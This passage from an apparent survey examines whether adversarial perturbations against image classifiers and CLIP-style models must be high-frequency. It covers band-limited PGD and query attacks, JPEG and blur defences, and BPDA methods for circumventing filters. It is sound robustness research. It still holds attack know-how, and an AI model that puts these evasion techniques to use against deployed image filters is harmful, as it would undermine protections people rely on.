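The 40% figure depends on several assumptions. A network's gradient changes as the perturbation grows, so the gradient at the original image may not predict how large a perturbation the finished attack needs. The Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, and if its perturbations exceeded the minimum by more in the full space than in the band, the true factor is above 1.6. The ratio also comes from errors averaged over images, which gives more weight to images that needed large perturbations.

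The formula gives an impossible result at the lowest frequencies. It puts 17% of the energy in the lowest 1/16 of each axis and 18% in the lowest 1/32, although the second block lies inside the first. This is probably because the error at 1/32 covers only the 56% of images on which the attack succeeded, which would be the easier ones. The noise experiment also disagrees slightly with the formula. It found the highest sensitivity per wave near 1/8, whereas the formula gives a higher average for the block at 1/16.

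Even so, a true factor of 8 is hard to believe. The attack found low-frequency perturbations only 1.6 times as long as the unrestricted ones. If the smallest possible perturbations differed by a factor of 8, those from the unrestricted attack would have to be at least five times as long as necessary, and Carlini-Wagner is designed to find short ones.

### The budget gap on CLIP

The best evidence for the efficiency version comes from Nie and colleagues. On CLIP, attacks confined to low frequencies needed an L∞ budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255. Nie and colleagues also used band-limited PGD to move CLIP's internal representation of an image as far as possible from its original value. Low-frequency perturbations moved it little, especially at budgets below 4/255, while middle- and high-frequency perturbations moved it much further.

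They also measured how much of the gradient's energy falls in each band for four versions of CLIP's image encoder. The low band held 9.8%, 11.0% and 10.7% for three of them, and 5.2% for the fourth, which takes larger images. They conclude that the vulnerability lies in the middle and high frequencies, which hold about 90% or more of the energy.

The bands may contain very different numbers of waves. Nie and colleagues give 0–30 as an example of a low-frequency range. If their gradient measurements use this range and it means cycles per image, the low band contains 5.6% of the waves in a 224×224 image and 2.5% in a 336×336 image, the size the fourth encoder takes. In all four encoders, the low band would then hold about twice as much energy as it would if the spectrum were flat. High-frequency attacks would be more efficient because there are so many more high-frequency waves to use, even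 though each is less useful on average. The efficiency version would then fail in a test that gave each band the same number of waves. This argument depends on a guess about the cut-off, but the guess explains why the low band's share of the energy halves when the image gets larger.

By the earlier formula, shares between 5.2% and 11.0% imply that a low-frequency attack needs 3.0 to 4.4 times the L2 norm of an unrestricted attack. The gap in the L∞ budgets is much larger, at eightfold, and the choice of norm may explain much of the difference. An L∞ attacker does best by changing every pixel by the full ε. This requires abrupt jumps from +ε to −ε, which a smooth perturbation can't make. Suppose the gradient is a single cosine. In units of ε times the cosine's amplitude, a square wave of height ε gains 2/π ≈ 0.64 per pixel, while a cosine of height ε gains only 0.5. The smooth attack therefore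 needs 1.27 times the budget, even though the whole gradient lies inside its band. When a perturbation combines many waves, the penalty can be larger, because the waves occasionally add up to a high peak and the budget limits the peak. A perturbation that can use 90% or more of the waves can come much closer to the ideal pattern of +ε and −ε.

Nie and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that the most damaging direction inherently conflicts with a low-frequency constraint, and they measure a consistently negative cosine similarity between the gradients of the two objectives. In their proof, however, they assume that an effective perturbation already lies almost entirely in high frequencies. The proof unsurprisingly shows that smoothing works against such a perturbation, but it can't establish that every effective perturbation must be almost entirely high-frequency.

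### Equal success on a vision-language model

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found no meaningful gap between bands. They attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, on 400 multiple-choice questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark. They used PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, filtering the perturbation after each sign step and then clipping it. The bands stayed largely separate in the spectra of the finished perturbations.

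| PGD attack at 8/255 | Attack success rate | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The low-frequency attack's success rate was 3.25 points below the high-frequency attack's, a difference of 13 questions out of 400 that could easily be chance. The low-frequency attack changed a slightly larger share of answers. Wani and colleagues conclude that the model is vulnerable across the spectrum, and the result counts against the claim that attacks on this model need high frequencies.

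The comparison is much weaker evidence about efficiency, because all three attacks may have had a larger perturbation budget than they needed. Nie and colleagues found that ordinary PGD at 1/255 reduced CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 63.6% to about 1%. If low-frequency attacks need eight times the budget, they should do about as much damage at 8/255 as high-frequency attacks do at 1/255, which may already be enough to fool the model nearly every time. Both results could therefore hold for the same model. Running the band-limited attacks at 1/255 or 2/255 would better test whether one band is more efficient.

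In a separate experiment, random noise from either band changed about half of the model's answers. This is odd, because rotating the image changed only 12% of them, and pasting text with a suggested answer onto it changed 19%. If unoptimised noise really flips half the answers, many of them must have been close to a tie, and attacks on such a model provide little evidence about which frequencies matter most. Still, PGD changed about 95% of answers in both bands, so optimising the perturbation clearly made it more effective in each.

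### Why the costs differ

The width of the band probably doesn't explain why CLIP resisted low-frequency attacks so much better than ResNet-50 did. A narrower band should make a model harder to attack. Guo and colleagues used waves of at most 13.5 cycles per image along each axis, a narrower range than the 0–30 used against CLIP, yet ResNet-50 was easier to attack.

The choice of norm explains some of the difference between the two results. Guo and colleagues compared L2 sizes, while Nie and colleagues compared L∞ budgets, which penalise smooth perturbations. The baselines also differ, one being an unrestricted attack and the other a high-frequency attack, but this should matter little when high frequencies hold 90% of the gradient's energy.

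The rest probably comes from the models. On the linear estimate, the lowest 1/64 of the waves held about 40% of the gradient's energy for the ResNet-50, while for CLIP a low band that was probably wider held at most 11%. The ResNet-50 is a convolutional network trained to name 1,000 classes, while CLIP, in the versions tested, is a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. These experiments can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training.

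Kouni and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether and how attacks should rely on particular frequencies. Their attack builds perturbations from overlapping wave patterns, each limited to part of the image, without selecting a frequency band. It caps a weighted sum of squares instead of the change at each pixel. On pre-trained ImageNet models other than the one it was computed on, the attack succeeded 74.5% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for a PGD attack that masks Fourier frequencies and 33.6% for AutoAttack. They matched the budgets by making the sets of allowed perturbations equal in volume. This is a reasonable convention, but it allows larger changes at single pixels than an L∞ budget does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

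### A smooth attack without a frequency mask

The previous section described an attack by Shaar and colleagues that changes an image generator's compressed code. This attack produces low-frequency perturbations without a mask. In spectra averaged over 100 images, the power of its perturbations fell more steeply with frequency than for any of the seven competing attacks.

The decoder and the attack's smoothing step both favour low frequencies, so this does not quite show that attacks can drift towards low frequencies without such a bias.

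Smoothing lowered the attack's average success rate from 98.2% to 89.9%. Across the smoothing strengths tested, the rate fell from 97.8% at the weakest to 82.3% at the strongest. Shaar and colleagues take this as a sign that smoothing removes components the attack needs. But smoothing also makes the perturbation smaller. In the comparison with and without smoothing, the image-quality figures imply that it cut the typical change per pixel value by about a quarter, so some of the lost success may be due to size instead of frequency.

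These perturbations are large by the standards of the field. The same figures imply that the *typical* change was about 20/255, above the nominal limit of 16/255, which the attack doesn't strictly enforce. Some of this change comes from the generator, since encoding and decoding an image without attacking it changes pixel values by about 13/255 and gives an attack success rate of 10.2%. The strongest competing attack made a typical change of about 11.5/255. The latent attack therefore shows that smooth perturbations can fool many classifiers at once, including ones the attacker never had access to, but it gives no evidence that they can do so within the usual limit on perturbation size.

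### Are low-frequency perturbations visible?

Even if all these attacks work, imperceptible perturbations might still have to be high-frequency if people can see low-frequency ones. Sharma and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations perceptible at an L∞ budget of 16/255. Nie and colleagues report conspicuous wavy artefacts at the same budget, and argue that low-frequency attacks on CLIP therefore don't meet the usual requirement that the change be imperceptible.

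On the other hand, Guo and colleagues describe all their low-frequency perturbations as imperceptible, and Maiya and colleagues also report imperceptible ones at smaller sizes. Differences in size probably explain most of this disagreement. A single smooth wave that peaks at 16/255 typically changes each pixel value by about 11/255. The attack that kept 1/8 of each axis typically changed each value by 2.1/255, about a fifth as much. However, Guo and colleagues seem to have judged visibility from a sample image, and a controlled test with viewers would be more convincing.

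Shaar and colleagues showed eight people 50 images from each of several attacks, along with 50 unmodified images, and asked whether each image was original or modified.

| Images shown | Judged original | Typical change per pixel value (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 91.5% | 0 |
| DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model | 57.0% | about 17/255 |
| GI-FGSM, a pixel-space attack | 19.2% | about 13/255 |
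| Latent attack | 19.0% | about 20/255 |
| P2FA, a pixel-space attack | 11.5% | about 11.5/255 |

People spotted the latent attack about as often as GI-FGSM, even though its changes were roughly one and a half times as large. They spotted P2FA more often, although its changes were the smallest of the four. At these sizes, smooth perturbations were no easier to notice than grainy ones. The test had eight viewers and used perturbations larger than 4/255, so it doesn't establish what people would notice at that size.

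For the ResNet-50, the objection fails if Guo and colleagues are right about what people can see, because their attack succeeded on every image. The objection is stronger for CLIP, where a low-frequency perturbation had to be visible to match a high-frequency attack at 2/255. But an attacker may not need to match it. The important measure is how often a low-frequency attack can fool the model at the largest budget that people don't notice, and a comparison at equal damage doesn't measure that.

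## Defences that filter out high frequencies

If attacks needed high frequencies, filtering them out before the image reaches the classifier would stop the attacks. Most of these filters have failed against attackers who take the filter into account or keep the perturbation smooth. Filters do undo many perturbations that an attacker computed without allowing for them, so the idea looked promising in 2016 and 2017.

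### How the filters remove fine detail

Blurring is the simplest method. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its surroundings, which multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2},$$

where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. With σ = 1, a wave of 0.05 cycles per pixel keeps 95% of its amplitude, one of 0.25 keeps 29%, and the fastest, at 0.5, keeps less than 1%. A sharp low-pass filter instead deletes every wave above a cut-off. *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018) tested one that keeps the Fourier frequencies within a radius of 65. On a 299×299 image, that is about 15% of all the waves.

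JPEG gets most of its compression by rounding the DCT coefficients of each 8×8 block, with a separate step size for each frequency. At quality 75, a common setting, the step sizes for brightness range from 5 for some of the lowest frequencies to about 60 for some of the highest.

JPEG's rounding erases small perturbations at frequencies where the image has little energy, but at low frequencies it only makes them coarser. Suppose a fine wave has a rounding step of 50 and the image's own coefficient is 3. A perturbation that raises the coefficient to 11 disappears, because both values round to 0. Now suppose a smooth wave has a step of 8. Natural images have large and varied coefficients for smooth waves, so a perturbation of 2 pushes the coefficient past a rounding boundary in about a quarter of blocks. The rounded value changes by 8 in those blocks, so the average change is still 2.

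A learned denoiser is a neural network that takes in an attacked image and outputs a cleaned one, with no fixed frequency cut-off. The denoiser that won the defence track of a competition at NeurIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, was trained to make the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it does to the original. What such a network removes depends on the attacks in its training data, so if these are mostly fine-grained, training does little to teach it to remove smooth perturbations.

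*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested JPEG alongside several other transformations, including bit-depth reduction, which rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Researchers often test the two together because both discard small differences, but bit-depth reduction is not a frequency filter.

### The first results with JPEG

Dziugaite and colleagues used FGSM at three L∞ budgets to attack OverFeat, an early convolutional network, on the ImageNet validation images. They then compressed the attacked images at quality 75. The network classified 58% of the unmodified images correctly.

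| FGSM budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy recovered (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

They called JPEG "far from a solution" and wrote that they didn't yet understand why it reversed small perturbations. Rounding is a likely explanation. If a perturbation changes every pixel value by 1 and spreads its energy evenly over the 64 waves of a block, each coefficient changes by about 1, and rounding removes that change wherever the image's own coefficient is near zero. If every pixel value changes by 10, each coefficient changes by about 10, which is more than the rounding step for several of the smoother waves.

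As a control, they took the change that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled it randomly among the pixels, and added the shuffled version to the attacked image instead. At 1/255, accuracy fell from 23% to 7%. So the recovery came from something specific to JPEG, and not every disturbance of the same size undoes an FGSM perturbation.

Das and colleagues reported much better results with a more elaborate defence. They retrained a small convolutional network on compressed images, once at each of nine quality levels from 100 down to 20. Each of the nine resulting networks classified the input at all nine levels, giving 81 votes. They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs resized to 48×48 pixels, using FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the prediction.

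| Dataset and attack | Original network | Ensemble with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.02 (about 5/255) | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs, no attack | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM at 0.08 (about 20/255) | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

The attacks targeted the original network, not the ensemble, so some of the recovery may have come from the change of model rather than from compression.

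The DeepFool result is weak evidence about frequency for another reason. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's success fell most steeply at quality 100, where JPEG rounds very little. Das and colleagues suggest that DeepFool's minimal perturbations are easy to remove and that they mainly change colour. Their JPEG step lowers colour resolution at every quality, which filters out fine colour detail, so high frequencies may have played a part. But DeepFool stops just after the prediction changes, so a small disturbance of almost any kind could change it back.

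Other early papers more directly attributed the benefit of compression to its effect on high frequencies. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) concluded that suppressing high-frequency content was the main reason compression helped against FGSM and its iterative version. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) agreed that JPEG's successes came from rounding high frequencies, but criticised earlier studies for using weak attacks such as FGSM, and found that standard JPEG didn't stop newer attacks.

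### Attackers who take the filter into account

None of these recoveries rules out other perturbations that fool the filter and classifier together.

For a blur or a sharp low-pass filter, an attacker who knows the defence can find those perturbations with ordinary PGD. Let G be the filter, so that the classifier sees Gx. By the chain rule, the gradient for the whole system is

$$\nabla_x L(\theta, Gx, y) = G^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(\theta, z, y)\Big|_{z=Gx}.$$

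Since Gᵀ is also a low-pass filter, this is the classifier's gradient with the high frequencies removed. If the filter is a sharp cut-off in the DCT, this gradient has the same form as the filtered gradient that Guo and colleagues used to confine their attacks to low frequencies. The filter therefore turns an ordinary attack into a low-frequency one without extra effort from the attacker.

A filter that kept only the lowest 1/8 of frequencies along each axis would leave a 224×224 picture with about as much detail as a 28×28 thumbnail. In return, the attacker would need a perturbation perhaps 1.6 times as large, judging by Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attack on ResNet-50. This is only an estimate, because their classifier saw sharp images, and one that sees only blurred images could be easier or harder to fool.

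JPEG is harder to attack with gradients because it involves rounding. The rounding function is flat except for sudden jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and PGD through a real JPEG step gets no useful gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls gradients "shattered" when a defence makes them non-existent or incorrect in this way. The system can then look robust because PGD fails, even though perturbations that would fool it exist.

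The usual way round this is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

1. Run the image through the actual filter and the classifier, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered image.
3. Treat the filter as if it had changed nothing, and use that gradient to update the unfiltered image.
4. Repeat, applying the actual filter each time.

An attacker can estimate gradients through a filter by treating its output as equal to its input. This works because a filter that preserves the picture changes it only slightly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used this and two related techniques to circumvent seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference.

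JPEG compression did badly in *Feature Distillation* (2018), which used 100 steps of BPDA to attack an Inception-v3 network. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 45% as the JPEG quality setting fell from 75 to 10, but at quality 10 accuracy on unmodified images was 61%, compared with 78% without compression. The paper's explanation is that BPDA puts a large perturbation into the lowest-frequency component of the JPEG blocks, which only very coarse rounding can remove. Bit-depth reduction gave no protection against the attack, and neither did rebuilding the image from parts of itself or from patches of other images.

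*Feature Distillation* proposed a modified JPEG table that did better than standard JPEG in its own tests. Two years later, *GraCIAS* (2020) tested both against 40 steps of BPDA with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. Standard JPEG gave no protection to three of the four networks: accuracy was 0% on ResNet-50, MobileNet and VGG16, and 9.8% on Inception-v3. With a variant labelled "JPEG DNN", which appears to be the *Feature Distillation* method, accuracy was 13.1% on Inception-v3, 0.35% on ResNet-50, 0% on MobileNet and 18.4% on VGG16. The budget was large, and because *GraCIAS* was promoting a rival defence, there was an incentive to show JPEG at its worst.

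These results refute the idea that filtering out high frequencies makes a model safe, which came with the claim that attacks need them. They are weaker evidence about the claim itself, because JPEG lets some high frequencies through and BPDA may use them. Attacks that use only low frequencies test the claim more directly.

### Fooling JPEG and bit-depth reduction by query

Guo and colleagues tested such an attack on ResNet-50 defended either by JPEG compression at quality 75 or by bit-depth reduction to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels per colour channel. They used the boundary attack because their attacker could see only whether the system still gave the original label. They chose 1,000 test images that the system classified correctly with the defence in place, so mistakes caused by the filter itself didn't count as successes.

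The ordinary boundary attack, which draws its steps from all frequencies, made no progress against either defence. With low-frequency steps, the attack reduced the mean squared error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. This is a typical change of about 8/255 per pixel value, at the limit Guo and colleagues set for an imperceptible perturbation. The attacker didn't need to know which transformation the defender had chosen.

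Defences such as JPEG slowed this kind of attack but did not stop it. On the undefended network, the low-frequency version needed a median of 1,128 queries to reach the same threshold.

Guo and colleagues explain their success by the fact that denoising transformations don't usually alter low frequencies. This explanation fits JPEG well but bit-depth reduction less well, because rounding pixel values has no frequency cut-off. The ordinary attack stalled against bit-depth reduction too, perhaps partly because rounding hides the effect of small random steps, so the attacker learns nothing from most queries.

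### Four masks of equal size

A low-frequency attack might succeed only because it has fewer directions to search, which makes the search easier and gives a transfer attack fewer ways to exploit quirks of the substitute model. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) separates this effect from the effect of frequency by using four masks that each keep the same number of DCT waves.

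Each mask keeps n² waves per colour channel of a 299×299 image, with n set to 256, 128, 64 or 32. At n = 128, that is about 18% of the waves. The ranges below follow from how the masks are constructed.

| Mask at n = 128 | Waves kept |
|---|---|
| Low | Up to about 64 cycles per image along both axes |
| Middle | The faster of the two axis frequencies is between about 96 and 115 cycles per image |
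| High | The faster of the two axis frequencies is above about 135 cycles per image |
| Random | Randomly chosen rows and columns of the DCT, averaged over three draws |

The low mask always beat the other three at the same n. All four would have helped about equally if the benefit came from having fewer dimensions, so the advantage came from using low frequencies. Smoothing the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, produced the same pattern as the low mask. The comparison is limited because the "middle" mask starts about two thirds of the way up the frequency range, which makes it more a second test of fairly high frequencies than of intermediate ones.

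The attack was a version of repeated FGSM that follows a running average of past gradients. Sharma and colleagues ran it on 1,000 images from the NeurIPS 2017 competition with an L∞ budget of 16/255, using one step or ten. They also ran ten-step attacks that tried to force a particular wrong label, with a budget of 32/255. The targets were a standardly trained network (NASNet), an adversarially trained network, and that second network behind the input transformations of the four top-placed defences:

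- the learned denoiser that won;
- random resizing and padding;
- a mixture of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations;
- median smoothing, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbours.

The competition entries used ensembles of classifiers, so Sharma and colleagues tested only the main components of these defences. Only the denoiser and the median smoothing are meant to remove fine detail.

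To attack the input transformations, the attacker computed each perturbation on the adversarially trained network without the transformation. Averaged over the four defences, low-frequency perturbations did much better than unrestricted ones in every setting. They succeeded as often against the winning denoiser as they did with no denoiser. This directly refutes the necessity version, because the attacker used only low frequencies and didn't need to know about the defence.

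When the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network itself, the low mask beat the unrestricted attack if only one step was allowed or if the attacker wanted a particular label. The unrestricted attack did as well when it had ten steps and any wrong label counted. An unrestricted attacker can also use every low-frequency perturbation, so a restriction can help an attacker with full access only when the unrestricted search misses good solutions.

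Against the standardly trained network, the low mask did worse than the unrestricted attack when the attacker had full access, and it didn't improve transfer from other standardly trained networks. It still beat the other three masks. That counts against the efficiency version, because the bands had equal numbers of waves and the attacks had the same L∞ budget. But the budgets were large, and the masks might rank differently at 2/255.

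Sharma and colleagues also computed perturbations on substitute networks and transferred them. When the attacker accepted any wrong label, the low-frequency mask again did much better against defended models. It didn't help attacks that aimed for a particular label, which rarely transfer. The defended models had looked much safer under unrestricted attacks, but under low-frequency attacks they were roughly as vulnerable as NASNet, and the remaining difference nearly vanished when the substitutes were themselves adversarially trained.

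They conclude that the robustness of these defences relied on perturbations being high-frequency. They leave open whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is intrinsically hard to achieve, or whether adversarial training had included too few low-frequency attacks. The main objection is that they found the low-frequency perturbations visible at the budget they used, 16/255. This matters if the goal is to stop imperceptible attacks, but the competition set that limit, and the defences were supposed to withstand any perturbation within it.

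### The same attack on CIFAR-10

The advantage of low frequencies disappeared on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on 1,000 test images, using ten PGD steps at 8/255 and only the low-frequency mask. The last column shows results for perturbations computed on another adversarially trained network of the same design.

| Lowest frequencies kept per axis, out of 32 | Highest frequency along an axis, cycles per image | Success with full access | Success by transfer |
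|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (unrestricted) | 15.5 | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24 | 11.5 | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16 | 7.5 | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 3.5 | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 26.5% | 20.0% |

Perturbations computed on a standardly trained network succeeded only about 14% of the time, whatever the width of the band.

When the attacker had full access to the network, the success rate fell from 54.6% to 26.5% as the band narrowed from 32 to 4. The network misclassifies 12.9% of test images with no attack, and attacks transferred from a standardly trained network had a nearly constant success rate of 14%, which suggests that the success rates include these errors. If they do, the attack itself accounts for about 42 points at full width and about 14 at the narrowest, which is a proportionally steeper fall.

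Still, the narrowest band contains only 16 of the 1,024 waves in each channel. An attack limited to a quarter of the waves (16 per axis) kept about 80% of its effect once the same errors were subtracted. High frequencies strengthened the attack, but most of its effect didn't depend on them.

The experiment didn't include the high, middle and random masks, so it can't show whether low frequencies are less useful than an equal number of other frequencies. The decline might only reflect the loss of dimensions. Sharma and colleagues argue that the results differ from those on ImageNet because 32×32 images are too small to have a varied spectrum.

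### A spectral defence for CLIP

The idea of filtering has survived in more sophisticated forms. Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR), which Nie and colleagues published in 2026, uses a low-pass filter to detect attacked images and to guide their repair. CSR runs when CLIP receives an image and needs no retraining:

1. Blur the image with a Gaussian low-pass filter.
2. Compare CLIP's internal representations of the original and blurred versions. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, treat the image as clean and leave it alone.
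3. Otherwise, take three gradient steps that change the image by at most 4/255. The steps move its representation towards that of the blurred version and away from that of the image as received.
4. Use the best of the resulting images.

Against ten-step PGD at 1/255, CSR raised CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from about 1% to 58.1% and lowered its accuracy on unmodified images by 0.7 points. A plain low-pass filter raised accuracy under attack to only 34.5% and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by about 7 points. Under a stronger attack at 4/255, on datasets that require fine distinctions, such as between pet breeds or car models, accuracy was 8.2% with the plain filter and 60.3% with CSR.

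Much of CSR's improvement over plain filtering comes from moving away from the received image. On general object-recognition datasets, accuracy under attack was 51.6% when CSR only moved towards the blurred version, 44.7% when it only moved away from the received image, and 69.8% when it did both.

The push away may work partly because a standard attack uses the correct label to drive the image away from the correct class, so reversing direction tends to lead back to it. This would explain why, on a dataset of aircraft models, CSR was right on 31.2% of attacked images but only 22.7% of unmodified ones. Removing a perturbation completely should at best restore the original accuracy. Nie and colleagues similarly suggest that attacked images carry information about the decision boundary, which CSR exploits. Reversing direction should help less against attacks that don't use the correct label,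 and CSR did do worse against them. On ImageNet at 4/255, its accuracy was about 60% when the attack pushed images away from the correct caption, but 48–50% when it pushed them away from their own original representation.

Nie and colleagues state that CSR assumes perturbations lie mainly in middle and high frequencies. They tested this assumption with an attack that alters an image's colours through smooth curves, one per channel, and CSR's accuracy fell to 3.7%. Blurring doesn't remove the misleading colours, so the blurred image no longer indicates the right answer. This attack has no L∞ budget, so the result doesn't show that small low-frequency perturbations would also defeat CSR.

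Nie and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about CSR. Such an attacker could add a loss term that keeps the original and blurred representations similar, so that the image passes the check and CSR doesn't repair it. The perturbation would then have to mislead CLIP in both versions, which would probably push it towards lower frequencies. In their measurements, low-frequency attacks on CLIP need a much larger perturbation budget, so CSR might still make attacks harder. But JPEG compression also looked strong until attackers allowed for it, and CSR's published accuracies apply only to attackers who don't allow for CSR.

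## CIFAR-10 compared with ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset. In their experiments, high frequencies do the most damage to standardly trained CIFAR-10 networks, while low and middle frequencies do the most damage to TinyImageNet and ImageNet networks. Other groups have found a similar contrast, which is enough to refute the claim that perturbations are inherently high-frequency. The cause is much less certain, because the datasets differ in many ways besides their frequencies.

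### Perturbation gradients

Maiya and colleagues first measured which frequencies in a perturbation affect the network's output most:

1. Attack a validation image with PGD under an L∞ budget, which gives a perturbation δ.
2. Take the highest class score y for the attacked image and compute its gradient with respect to δ.
3. Apply the DCT to this gradient.
4. Average the result over the validation set.

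The quantity they average is

$$D\left(\nabla_\delta\, y(x+\delta)\right),$$

where D is the DCT. A large value for some wave means that adding a little more of that wave would change the score a lot.

The large values were towards the high frequencies for CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, but in the low and middle frequencies for TinyImageNet and ImageNet networks.

Maiya and colleagues treat the perturbation gradient as proportional to the perturbation's own spectrum, but this is only roughly true. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which combines the scores of all classes, and a finished perturbation is the sum of steps taken at different points. So the perturbation gradient mainly shows what the network is sensitive to near the attacked image.

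The shades in the maps also reflect only the rank of each value, not its size. This is because Maiya and colleagues adjusted the maps with histogram equalisation, which spreads the values evenly over the available shades. For example, four waves with values of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 5.00 would appear in four evenly spaced shades.

This may explain why Yin and colleagues saw a nearly uniform spectrum for a network with standard training, probably also on CIFAR-10. A spectrum tilted slightly towards high frequencies would look almost flat in an ordinary plot, but the tilt would look pronounced after equalisation.

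### Attacking one frequency at a time

A more direct test is to attack the network with one frequency at a time and see which attack lowers accuracy most. Maiya and colleagues did this for each of their 64 numbered frequencies. For frequency f, their L∞ attack takes the step

$$\delta_f = \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(D^{-1}\left(M_f \odot D(\nabla_x L)\right)\right),$$

where α is the step size and the mask M_f keeps only frequency f. If the transform works block by block, the attacker has few choices. In each block and colour channel, a step can only add or subtract a fixed pattern. That makes 48 choices per step on a 32×32 colour image and 2,352 on a 224×224 one.

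The attacks on ResNet-18 networks had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. With standard training, high-frequency attacks lowered accuracy more than low-frequency attacks on CIFAR-10, but less on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness*, the later version of the work, identifies standardly trained CIFAR-10 networks as the only case in which high-frequency attacks did more damage.

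This is a good test of the efficiency version of the claim. Each attack uses a single frequency, so high frequencies have no advantage from there being more of them. The sign step also changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, so smooth and fine patterns have similar L2 norms. On this evidence, the efficiency version is true for ResNet-18s with standard training on CIFAR-10 and false for those on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

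As in other band-limited L∞ attacks, the sign step moves some energy out of the chosen frequency. Across the waves of an 8×8 block, 67% to 100% of a step's energy stays in the chosen wave. The smoothest waves lose energy to finer ones, and the finest to smoother ones. This leakage should make the attacks more alike, so the true contrast between high and low frequencies may be larger than measured.

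Attacks on wider frequency ranges, using a version of AutoAttack, showed the same trends. Maiya and colleagues used slightly smaller budgets for the standardly trained CIFAR-10 network in this test, perhaps because the full budget would have fooled it in every range and hidden any differences between ranges.

The wavelet-based query attack on CIFAR-10 described earlier suggests the opposite, because it did better in the lowest band than in the highest. But its perturbations were much larger, and a query attacker can't follow the gradient to the most efficient perturbation, so this result is weaker evidence about efficiency at ordinary perturbation sizes.

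### Removing frequencies from training images

Maiya and colleagues also tested which frequencies a network needs in order to classify unmodified images. They divided the 64 frequencies into four equal bands and trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted part of one band. With nine deletion rates and four bands, this took 36 networks per dataset. They then tested every network on complete images.

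Deleting 90% of the lowest band (frequencies 0–15) had very different effects.

| Dataset | Approximate loss of accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 |
| TinyImageNet | 10 |
| ImageNet | 35 |

Deleting nearly all of the highest band (frequencies 48–63) had little or no effect on the TinyImageNet and ImageNet networks.

The CIFAR-10 network could evidently learn to classify well from images with few low frequencies. This makes it plausible that it relied more on high frequencies, which an attacker could exploit. But this isn't direct evidence about attacks, and part of the difference may come from the difficulty of the task. A damaged image may keep enough clues to identify one of ten broad classes, but too few to identify one of 1,000 classes that include many breeds of dog.

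In another test, they deleted one frequency from a finished network's input and measured how much the score for a class changed. For a class c and a frequency f, this "occlusion score" is

$$O_f(x) = \left|h(x)^c - h(x_{\hat f})^c\right|,$$

where h(x)^c is the score for class c and x_f̂ is the image without frequency f. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the scores were already higher for low frequencies with standard training. An earlier paper had used the measure only on CIFAR-10 and concluded that adversarial training moves a network's attention from high to low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues object that this doesn't hold for datasets where the network favoured low frequencies from the start.

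The occlusion score is biased toward low frequencies, because natural images have most of their energy there and deleting a low frequency usually changes the image more. This bias affects all the datasets, so comparing ImageNet with CIFAR-10 is more informative than looking at the ImageNet scores alone.

### Filtering finished perturbations

Researchers can also split a finished perturbation into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and add each part separately to the original image, without filtering the image itself. Maiya and colleagues object to filtering the whole attacked image because low frequencies carry much of what identifies the object. Removing them lowers accuracy whether or not they contain the attack.

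*Rethinking Adversarial Examples Exploiting Frequency-Based Analysis* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Three of the attacks had L∞ budgets: FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is similar to PGD but has no random start. The other three, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the boundary attack, search for perturbations with a small L2 norm.

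FGSM, BIM and PGD produced mainly low-frequency perturbations on MNIST and ImageNet but mainly high-frequency ones on CIFAR-10. On each dataset, the dominant frequencies were also the more harmful ones.

| Dataset | Cut-off, cycles per image | Share of waves below the cut-off (calculated) | Fall in accuracy from the low-frequency part | Fall in accuracy from the high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
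| MNIST | 8 | about 26% | 37.3% | 7.8% |
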